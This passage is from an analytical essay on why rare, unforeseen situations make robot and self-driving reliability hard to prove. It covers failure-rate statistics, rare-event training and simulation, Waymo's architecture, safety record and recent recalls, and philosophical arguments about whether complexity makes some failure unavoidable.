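Counting failures avoids the sorting problem. The earlier calculation for failure-free runs is called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

GEN-1 folded 200 boxes in a row without intervention, which by this rule puts its failure rate below 1.5 per cent. That agrees with the 99 per cent success rate Generalist reports for the task. But a robot that fails one time in a hundred would fold 200 boxes in a row without failing only 13 per cent of the time. So GEN-1 is somewhat better than 99 per cent, or it was lucky, or the company chose a good stretch from a longer record. A robot with a 1 per cent failure rate needs about 650 boxes on average to produce a streak of 200, or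 little more than two hours of folding at GEN-1's speed.

The 1,800 blocks are stronger evidence, with an upper limit of about one failure in 600. But a robot that failed once in a thousand blocks would still have about one chance in six of handling 1,800 blocks without a failure. Generalist doesn't explain how it selected either run, and the rule of three holds only if the length of the run was fixed in advance, or at least not chosen because the run went well. "Without intervention" is also a weaker condition than "without a mistake", since a robot can fold a box badly without anybody stepping in.

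For serious accidents, the rule requires enormous amounts of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, applied it to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

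Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take far longer. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, testers would have to record about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough for a first result on injuries.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that nobody may therefore be able to gauge their safety accurately until a great many are on the road. That is roughly what happened. Waymo's robotaxis had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, mostly while carrying paying passengers or driving to pick them up.

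### Where the assumptions fail

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini on the RAND argument's assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The formula for the unseen share similarly assumes that frequencies stay fixed, and also that encounters are independent. Reading the unseen share as a failure rate adds the assumption that learning about one kind of situation doesn't help with any other. All three assumptions about the unseen share are false to some degree, though the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

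The frequencies of situations change as products and habits change. Manufacturers bring out new packaging and appliances, and every new kind starts out unseen, so U(n) stops falling once new kinds arrive as fast as the robots discover old ones. People also change their habits because of the robot. A family that trusts it to clear the table may stop checking the mugs, and then more hearing aids reach the dishwasher. Pedestrians who learn that a robotaxi always stops may step out in front of one more often. Habits can also change in ways that make accidents rarer, and after one accident the family will probably keep the hearing aid somewhere else.

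Encounters are rarely independent. Ben-Hamou and colleagues acknowledge this for language, where each word depends on the words before it. A thousand evenings in one home involve the same mugs and the same habits, so they reveal far fewer kinds of situation than one evening in each of a thousand homes. For the same reason, 1,800 similar blocks on one table are weak evidence about a different table.

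Dependence also makes failures happen together. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights across a city, every robotaxi there faces the same unusual situation at once. An average failure rate doesn't show that failures can cluster this way. But a developer can also deliberately break independence by choosing homes that differ as much as possible, and the unseen share then falls faster than the formula predicts.

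The assumption about learning matters most, because a new kind of situation doesn't have to end in failure. The overall failure rate has two parts:

failure rate = U × (failure rate on new kinds) + (1 − U) × (failure rate on known kinds)

If 11 per cent of encounters are of new kinds and the robot fails at one in twenty of those, new kinds cause a failure in about 0.55 per cent of all encounters. Halving either factor halves that figure. With *a* = 1.2, halving U(n), the share of encounters that are of new kinds, takes 64 times as much data. A network that generalized well enough to halve its failure rate on new kinds would achieve the same reduction without the extra data. π0.7's T-shirt folding on an unfamiliar pair of arms suggests that such improvements are possible, and this is the best argument against drawing a pessimistic conclusion from U(n).

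Generalization can also cause errors. The freshly glued bowl looks like every other bowl the robot has washed, so a network that generalizes from those bowls will do the wrong thing with high confidence. The formula's other term matters too, because a robot may have seen a situation without having learned to handle it. Physical Intelligence needed 1,200 practice attempts to fix one fault with one T-shirt.

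### The curse of rarity

Research on self-driving cars offers an explanation of why networks learn so little from rare events even when the data includes them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University use the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that safety-critical events are so infrequent, among so many variables, that most of the available data contains very little information about them.

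The training algorithm uses an estimate called the gradient to decide in which direction to change each weight, and it computes this estimate by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose one example in a million is safety-critical, and the others contribute nothing, on average, to learning about safety. In any particular batch, the ordinary examples' effects on the weights don't cancel out exactly, and the resulting noise hides the effect of the safety-critical example.

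Liu and Feng compare this estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero. Both have the same average, but if one example in 10^r is critical, where *r* is the rarity, the variance of the first is at least 10^r times as large. For one in a million, *r* is 6. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, ordinary training would then need at least a million times as much data for an equally precise gradient.

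The factor of a million depends on critical and ordinary examples producing gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true mainly early in training, when the weights are still random. Once a network drives well on an empty road, more examples of empty road presumably produce only small gradients, so the penalty should be smaller. I would therefore treat the factor as an explanation of the problem, not a measurement of its size.

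Liu and Feng also hold that it doesn't matter whether the distribution has a long tail. That is fair for events already in the data, but not for the unseen share. The unseen share vanished quickly with a thousand equally rare events, but barely changed with a power law with *a* = 1.2.

Learning from critical events gets harder as a car becomes safer, because it has fewer of them. Standard methods for giving rare examples more weight work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but in driving the ratio of ordinary to critical events often exceeds a million to one.

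One remedy is to train only on the critical examples, but someone has to identify them. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), explains why crashes alone are not enough. The network also needs near misses, so that it can compare what ended badly with what worked. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be uninformative, because nothing dangerous was happening yet.

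Software could pick out dangerous moments if it could predict them. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) try to estimate the probability that a critical event will follow from the current state within a given time. They found that existing methods either raised too many alarms or missed real dangers, a dilemma that novelty detectors in a home also face. They train their own model in stages, increasing the concentration of critical events in the data at each stage.

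### Simulating what has not happened

A simulator can produce dangerous situations as often as its users like. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) proposes using one to estimate how often things go wrong. This means choosing a continuous measure, such as the shortest time to collision during a drive, and estimating how often it would fall below a safe threshold in ordinary traffic. The paper proposes this instead of proving that a car always behaves correctly, because a proof would require a definition of "correctly". People may disagree, for example, about whether a car should run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

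Importance sampling makes such estimates faster. The simulator generates a dangerous manoeuvre, say, a thousand times as often as it occurs in reality, and each occurrence counts for only a thousandth as much. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of this method can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most applications have covered short scenes with few other road users. In their approach, dense reinforcement learning, the simulated drivers around the car learn to make dangerous moves by training only on the critical moments. This greatly reduced the variance. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation (2026)* cites this line of work as evidence that a learned search can expose a car's failures.

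All these estimates depend on the simulator's traffic model. If the model underestimates how often pedestrians step into the road, the estimated risk will be too low. Any kind of event that the model can't produce is treated as impossible.

Newer simulators can produce far more kinds of event. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented one built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos. It generates both camera images and lidar data (distance measurements by laser), and engineers can request a scene in plain language. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The simulator can generate events that Waymo's cars have never recorded because Genie 3 learned from other people's videos. Waymo gives no figure for how much safer this has made its cars.

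Two months later, during severe weather in San Antonio, a Waymo car drove into a flooded, impassable road. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the defect could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something, so the fault was more likely in how it responded. Simulating a flood in a cul-de-sac would not necessarily have revealed this fault, and Waymo has not said whether it trained or tested its cars on that scene. The episode shows that being able to simulate floods doesn't ensure that the cars can handle them, though it doesn't show that simulation is useless, since nobody counts the accidents it prevented.

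### Searching the recordings

Rare events that the cars have recorded are more trustworthy than simulated ones, but someone has to find them in the recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs for them. Software had already labelled the objects in the recordings and tracked their movements. Waymo then used rules based on those labels, together with a model that processes images and text, to pick out candidates in categories such as construction zones, cyclists, and animals or furniture on the road.

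In one test, this search reduced 6,391,012 miles to 6,888, or 0.1 per cent. People then reviewed the candidates and kept about 30 per cent, leaving 0.03 per cent of the original distance. Training on the result would raise the concentration of difficult situations more than 3,000-fold, which is the kind of gain needed under Liu and Feng's theorem.

Once researchers have found these cases, they still have to decide what the car should have done. Many cases have several good answers, which may include leaving the road. Experts therefore scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 for selected moments. This is practical for a few thousand recordings, but not for millions of miles of driving.

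A search can find only events that the cars encountered. A kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles has only about a 6 per cent chance of being in 6.4 million miles of logs. The search also misses events that the labelling software fails to detect. The dataset does include a category of scenes that people chose by hand and another for scenes that fit no other category, which helps with events that the rules don't describe.

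### Sharing a failure across a fleet

Robots have a big advantage over people because a software update can pass what one robot learns to all the others. A fleet also collects experience faster. If *a* = 2, 3,800 cars would cut the unseen share about 62-fold compared with one car driving for the same time, but if *a* = 1.2, they would cut it only about fourfold. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week meets a one-in-a-million-trips event about every two weeks, while a human driver will probably never meet it.

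After the flood, Waymo quickly shared an update across its fleet. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, all affected vehicles had received the interim update by 20 April, ten days before Waymo filed the recall. But the update tightened weather restrictions and changed the maps to keep the cars away from flooded roads, and engineers were still working on the full remedy in mid-May.

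A fleet can also repeat a failure before anyone fixes it. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after at least 13 cases in which cars drove into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in several of these cases the cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Construction zones were already a known kind of situation, with their own category in the search that Xu and colleagues described eight months earlier.

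## Robotaxis as a test of both remedies together

Waymo's robotaxis are the closest existing test of the two remedies together. They have far more experience of acting in the world than any household robot. By June 2026 they had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, which would take nearly 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour. That is more than 20 times the half a million hours of recordings on which Generalist pretrained GEN-1. The cars' software also keeps explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate component checks each planned path.

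Driving is easier than housework in that a car can only steer, speed up and slow down, and mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a robot that clears a table has to handle everything on it. But streets are open-ended too, and driving mistakes can kill people. The service is also large enough to meet a great many situations. In early December it had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

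### From sensors to a checked path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the software turns sensor data into a path. A neural network called the sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar and radar over time. It produces an explicit, labelled list of the objects around the car, as well as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that can carry details the software has no label for.

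A second, slower network interprets unusual scenes. It is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. Suppose a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear. Based on geometry alone, the car could drive past, but the vision-language model can signal that it should turn round or take another route.

A third network, the world decoder, receives the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do, maps the road in detail and proposes a path for the car. The validation layer, a runtime monitor, then checks that path and can reject it.

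Waymo trains very large versions of these models and then trains smaller ones to imitate them, because the large ones can't run in a car. The cars improve through two cycles of learning. In one, they practise in simulation by reinforcement learning. In the other, a program called the critic picks out poor driving from recordings made on the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples. The company tests the new version in simulation and puts it on the road after a safety review. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those drivers did.

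### How far this is neurosymbolic

Waymo's system plausibly counts as neurosymbolic under the broad definition that Chiatti and colleagues use, because it combines neural networks with explicit objects, a map and traffic rules. But it works very differently from the Tower of Hanoi robot, in which a symbolic planner searched for a sequence of legal moves and the networks carried it out. In a Waymo car, a network proposes the path, and the explicit part mainly helps to check it.

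This arrangement avoids one weakness of symbolic planners. The kitchen robot's software left out the hearing aid when it translated the image into symbols for the planner. Waymo's path-proposing network also receives the embeddings, so a detail without a symbol can still affect the driving. But Waymo says the explicit objects and road map make strong safety checks possible, so the checker could have difficulty with a hazard missing from them.

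Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes the checker as a separate "AI-based safety system" that compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws. It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, which makes the checker look less symbolic. The limits may be fixed while a network predicts whether the car is about to break them. Waymo doesn't disclose how it divides the work between rules and networks, so it is safest to call the system mostly neural, with explicit descriptions in the middle and some explicit rules at the end.

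The same post sets out Waymo's case against purely end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo argues that engineers can't easily understand how such a network reaches its decisions, and that they need an independent check before they can trust it. Waymo still wants data, rather than hand-written rules, to determine what matters, so it has replaced many small, specialised modules with a few large models. It also trains the whole chain of networks together, as the makers of end-to-end systems do, but it insists on keeping something explicit that can be checked.

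Waymo cites its safety record in support. That record reflects the whole system, including lidar, detailed maps and remote staff who can give the car guidance in confusing scenes, so it can't show how much the checker contributes. A better test would be to run the same software in simulation with and without the checker and compare the number of crashes and traffic violations.

### What the safety record measures

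Waymo computes its own crash statistics and publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the calculation. Its crash counts come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo adjusts this benchmark to give more weight to areas where its own cars drive most. Crashes count regardless of who was at fault.

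The table covers the miles up to June 2026. Waymo publishes the percentages, from which one can work out most of the approximate counts.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |

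The figure of 95 per cent is based on about three crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent, which is still a large improvement. A few misclassified crashes would change this figure more than the figures in the other rows. Waymo needs the police report to classify a crash as serious, and it records the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

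Unreported crashes probably make Waymo look worse than it is, because Waymo doesn't correct the human benchmark for them in the rows for serious crashes and airbags. But the benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. A study of insurance claims suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. The insurer Swiss Re led earlier work of this kind with Waymo.

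There is also some evidence from outside the company. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company had more cars on the road.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for reliable statistics, and has no separate figure for deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and only for a comparison with the national death rate. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the places where it drives.

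The record supports a claim about how often robotaxis have serious crashes on city streets. Even if three crashes in 271 million miles was lucky, the true rate is probably below one in 30 million miles. But this rate is an average over many versions of the software, and any update can introduce a new fault.

### School buses and floods

An update introduced such a fault in late summer 2025. The best account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the regulator, NHTSA, published. Manufacturers write these reports, so the explanation of the cause is Waymo's own.

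Drivers in the United States generally have to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. This design caused no known problems until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

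Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, but no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped took priority over getting out of the way. It filed the recall in December.

The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete. They may have had causes other than the original fault, but the danger to children getting off the bus is the same.

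Federal investigators are also examining an accident near a school. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the middle of a street in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

The flood in San Antonio came next, on 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) confirms that the car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going, so perception was not the main problem. The flood washed the empty car off the road.

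The weather and map restrictions Waymo introduced that day apparently weren't enough. In May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the flooding problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (1 December 2026).

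### Closed lanes, three times

The construction-zone failures also began in April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in which cars drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and entered planned construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways where necessary until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane and entered an active construction zone.

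Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The software update for the June recall was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them higher among the hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

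The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight more closed-lane cases between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles marked the closures in the first eight cases. It also reports that Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits on 6 November, three days before the last three cases, in which cars drove past cones into a construction zone.

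California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited their repeated entries into construction zones and an incident on Interstate 280 in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country.

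On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes and the other concerned a police officer. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

### An instruction that disappeared from view

On 8 May, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car recognised an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo traced the accident to software that didn't adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault,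 and it finished updating the cars on 6 November.

The car interpreted the instruction correctly but lost track of it while it still applied. The kitchen robot's planner made the opposite mistake by keeping a statement that had become false. After the wash, its description still had a dry hearing aid on the dining table.

A symbolic system that stored a statement such as "the officer has told me to wait" would keep it by default. This makes the instruction easier to remember, but someone would still have to work out the rules for deleting it. A new signal from the officer should cancel the instruction, and so should the officer's departure, but the system may not be able to tell whether the officer has left or is hidden by a passing lorry. If it kept the instruction until it saw a new signal, it could block an intersection for an hour after the police had left.

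Waymo's August post gives an officer's hand signals as an example of what its vision-language model helps the car understand. Better gesture recognition would not have prevented this collision, because the car had already recognised the gesture.

### The case for ordinary defects

These failures involved school buses, closed lanes and police officers directing traffic, all of which learner drivers have to know about. They seem more foreseeable than hearing aids in mugs, so we can learn little from them about the share of situations that nobody has seen before.

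Earlier recalls followed a similar pattern. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists cases involving a towed vehicle, a wooden utility pole, gates and chains. NHTSA investigated a series of incidents with Waymo's software and found that several involved clearly visible objects it would expect a competent driver to avoid.

The school bus fault is the strongest evidence for this reading. According to Waymo, the cars didn't behave this way before the update. The software had changed between July and September 2025, while school buses had become no more complicated. Testing the new predictions on enough stopped buses should have revealed the fault before release.

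Waymo takes a similar view of its recent recalls. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls them "standard steps" as the company expands to more complex driving. Expansion explains part of the pattern. The fleet has grown roughly tenfold since a recall of 444 cars in February 2024, and the cars started using California's freeways only in November 2025. A company that adds cars and kinds of road should expect new recalls, even if it permanently fixes every old fault.

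### The case for an unavoidable residue

The repeated failures are harder to explain as ordinary defects. Waymo identified the closed-lane problem in April, May and June, changed its procedures and software, and still had 11 cases in the autumn. The single database category "construction zone" covers lanes that workers close with a sign, a row of cones, a parked lorry or a moving patrol car. A system can learn to handle most of these arrangements and still fail at a new one.

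Hogan argues more broadly in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity in which people constantly improvise. When California's highway patrol wants to slow traffic, for example, a patrol car zigzags across the lanes with its lights on. Hogan had never heard of this manoeuvre before encountering it, but knew from common sense to stay behind the police. A robotaxi would also have to handle variations, such as a person directing traffic who may not be a police officer, or an officer who sends it onto a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Hogan thinks there are a million more such questions, but expects Waymo to solve them one recall at a time. This implies a long series of failures and leaves open whether they will ever end.

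Several of the failures also involved conflicting priorities. The car in San Antonio detected the water but didn't stop. Near school buses, cars put getting out of the way ahead of staying put, and in some construction zones they may have put avoiding another hazard ahead of respecting the closure. With 20 priorities, 190 pairs could conflict, and the right choice for each pair can depend on the circumstances. Engineers can correct any one ranking, but each correction may change what the car does in other situations. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from the complexity of the software as well as the complexity of the streets.

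Both readings have to account for the validation layer, which Waymo describes as checking every proposed path against traffic laws. Its cars still drove past stopped school buses and into closed lanes. If the layer was working as described, either it had no rule for these situations, or it failed to detect that the rule applied, or another priority overrode the rule. Like a symbolic planner, an explicit check depends on an accurate description of the scene and an adequate set of rules.

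On present evidence, each failure looks like an ordinary defect with an identifiable cause. Engineers may still be unable to eliminate all such failures, because if new ordinary defects kept appearing, some failures would always remain. The no-surprise claim fails either way, because Waymo's methods didn't enable it to anticipate these failures in time. The rate claim for serious crashes on city streets still stands, since nearly all the failures described in the recall reports from December 2025 onwards ended without a collision.

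### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The number of failures per encounter would be more informative than a list of recalls, because eleven closed-lane cases could be 11 out of 500 closures or 11 out of 500,000. If the failures are ordinary defects, the rate for each kind of situation should fall after a fix and stay low. If some failures are unavoidable, the rate for each known kind of situation may fall while the overall rate levels off, because new kinds keep causing failures. The comparison would have to cover the same cities and roads throughout, or expansion into new areas would distort it.

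The timing of the closed-lane cases would also help identify their cause. The recall documents count the latest cases from 1 October, more than three months after Waymo began returning to freeways. At the October rate of eight cases in 37 days, the cars would have had about 21 in those earlier months. If there were none, something probably changed, such as the software or the roads the cars used. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August. A sudden rise after an update would suggest a defect like the one with the school buses. If the cases had been occurring at a steady low rate since June, the June remedy had not covered a wide enough variety of situations.

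Waymo's internal records could also show what the software's explicit description contained just before each failure. If the description correctly marked the lane as closed and the car entered anyway, engineers would need to correct the priorities or the checker. If the description showed the lane as open, the problem was grounding, and a stricter rule about closed lanes would not have helped. The June recall report allows for both causes but doesn't give the number of cases for each.

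The most direct test would use road closures that Waymo's engineers had not seen. Independent testers could set up many arrangements of cones, signs, vehicles and people on a closed road, keep some of them secret, and test each new software version on them all. If the cars did equally well on the familiar and the secret arrangements, the earlier failures were probably fixable defects. If they kept doing worse on the secret ones, that would suggest Waymo was fixing individual cases without catching up with the variety of situations on the road. The California DMV will consider lifting the freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Results from new closures would be much stronger evidence than results from the closures that caused the last recalls.

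## Arguments that complexity makes some failure unavoidable

Waymo keeps fixing faults, and new ones keep appearing. This pattern is consistent with slow progress towards very few failures, but also with a limit that no engineering can overcome. Philosophers, sociologists and mathematicians have argued on general grounds that such limits exist. Some of their arguments are sound, but most show less than people who cite them against robots think.

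### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most ambitious case. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be built, meaning AI that is at least as intelligent as people or copes at least as well with the problems of the human world. In their view, building an AGI would require emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which in turn would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They think no such model is possible for a system as complex as the brain, and they extend the claim to animals as clever as crows.

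A kitchen robot doesn't have to emulate anybody's brain. But Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also argue directly about open-ended environments. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. A computer can do only what some mathematical model, written or learned, allows it to compute.
2. A learned model comes with a guarantee only if the situations in use follow the same fixed distribution as the training data.
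3. Open-ended environments contain complex systems, so the situations in use always depart from the training data.
4. Nobody can write down an adequate model of a complex system by other means.
5. Therefore no machine can master an open-ended environment.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) use "complex" as a technical term defined by seven properties, which Simon (2023) lists in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. A household has most of them. Its elements come and go, and the kinds of element change too, as when a family gets a dog or an air fryer. How the elements interact also depends on what kind of thing they are. Masses and velocities are enough to predict a planet's path, but a toddler and a grandmother will react differently to the same approaching robot.

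A household is also driven, which means that a supply of energy keeps it from settling down. Unlike a cup of coffee, which cools to room temperature and stays there, a family that has finished breakfast will soon be making lunch. Context-dependence means that the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. For example, hearing aids had nothing to do with the washing-up for weeks, until one ended up in a mug.

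Another property, force overlay, means that all four basic forces of physics act together. This is hard to connect with a robot's failures, because several forces also hold a mug together, and a robot can pick up the mug without a theory of how they combine.

In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow into large ones. Suppose the error in predicting a ball's path among chair legs doubles every second. Measuring the ball's starting position ten times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only 3.3 seconds, because 2^3.3 is about 10. Long forecasts are therefore impractical, but a robot that measures the ball's position ten times a second needs to forecast only the next tenth of a second, in which the error grows by about 7 per cent.

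The last property is non-ergodicity, which means that the average over time in one history can differ from the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Over many gamblers, average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. A typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After 100 rounds, gamblers who started with £100 have on average about £13,000, but the typical one has 52p. For the same reason, an average over 10,000 homes can be a poor guide to what one family will experience over ten years.

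However, the gamble is easy to model because its odds never change, and anyone who has watched enough rounds can work out both averages. So non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to learn, and the argument depends on the further claim that the distribution keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity.

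### From "no guarantee" to "no machine can"

Landgrebe and Smith are right that good test results guarantee nothing once the distribution of situations has changed. But the robot won't necessarily fail, and how much its failure rate can rise depends on the size of the change. Suppose a robot fails in 1 per cent of familiar situations, and one situation in 50 is now new. Even if it fails in every new one, its overall failure rate is about 3 per cent. To show that the robot can't cope, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the change is large, but their argument shows only that there is some change. The argument does cast doubt on long-term claims about failure rates, because nobody knows in advance how much a kitchen will change.

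In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport disputes the claim that adequate models are impossible. He distinguishes between claiming that nobody knows how to model something and claiming that nobody ever could. Alan Turing proved a claim of the second kind about the halting problem. He showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say that adequate models are mathematically impossible too, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. Instead, they survey the known methods and cite Feynman and Heisenberg, who thought the necessary breakthrough would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, which people later developed.

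He also notes that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. If so, the claim that nobody can model complex systems is true by definition, and the argument still needs proof that a kitchen is a complex system in the respects that matter to a robot.

Even without new mathematics, an imperfect model may be good enough. In the book's own terms, a model is adequate if its departures from reality don't matter for its purpose. For example, a robot can fold a towel to within two centimetres without predicting where each thread will lie.

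Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which is close to the no-surprise claim. Rapaport replies that such cars need only have fewer serious accidents than people do, and that they may manage this even if some of their accidents are of a new kind. Waymo's record on city streets supports him so far. He adds that every useful model has to leave things out, because an agent that attended to everything could never act. A balloonist, for example, is better off ignoring the individual atoms of the gas.

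The makers of the kitchen robot also failed to account for what people keep in mugs. Nobody can be sure in advance that an omission will stay harmless. In his reply, Rapaport therefore defends the coping claim but gives up the no-surprise claim.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, raises a dilemma about the word "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the stock market and other people, then people don't cope either. They pack both sun lotion and an umbrella, lose money on shares and accidentally offend their friends. If coping means muddling through with rules of thumb, then computers can use rules of thumb too. Avoiding the dilemma would require showing that people muddle through by some means that no computer could imitate. Landgrebe and Smith do hold that the brain responds adequately to situations it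 hasn't prepared for in a way that mathematics can't capture, but that is the point in dispute.

### Building and controlling without a complete model

People have long controlled machines that they could not fully model. Simon mentions the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weights spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, they swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. The governor works without a forecast of the load or a theory of turbulent steam, because it corrects each error as it arises.

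Feedback works only if the error can be detected and corrected before the damage is permanent. A robot that drifts to the left while carrying a mug can correct itself in time, but one that is about to wash a hearing aid it hasn't noticed can't.

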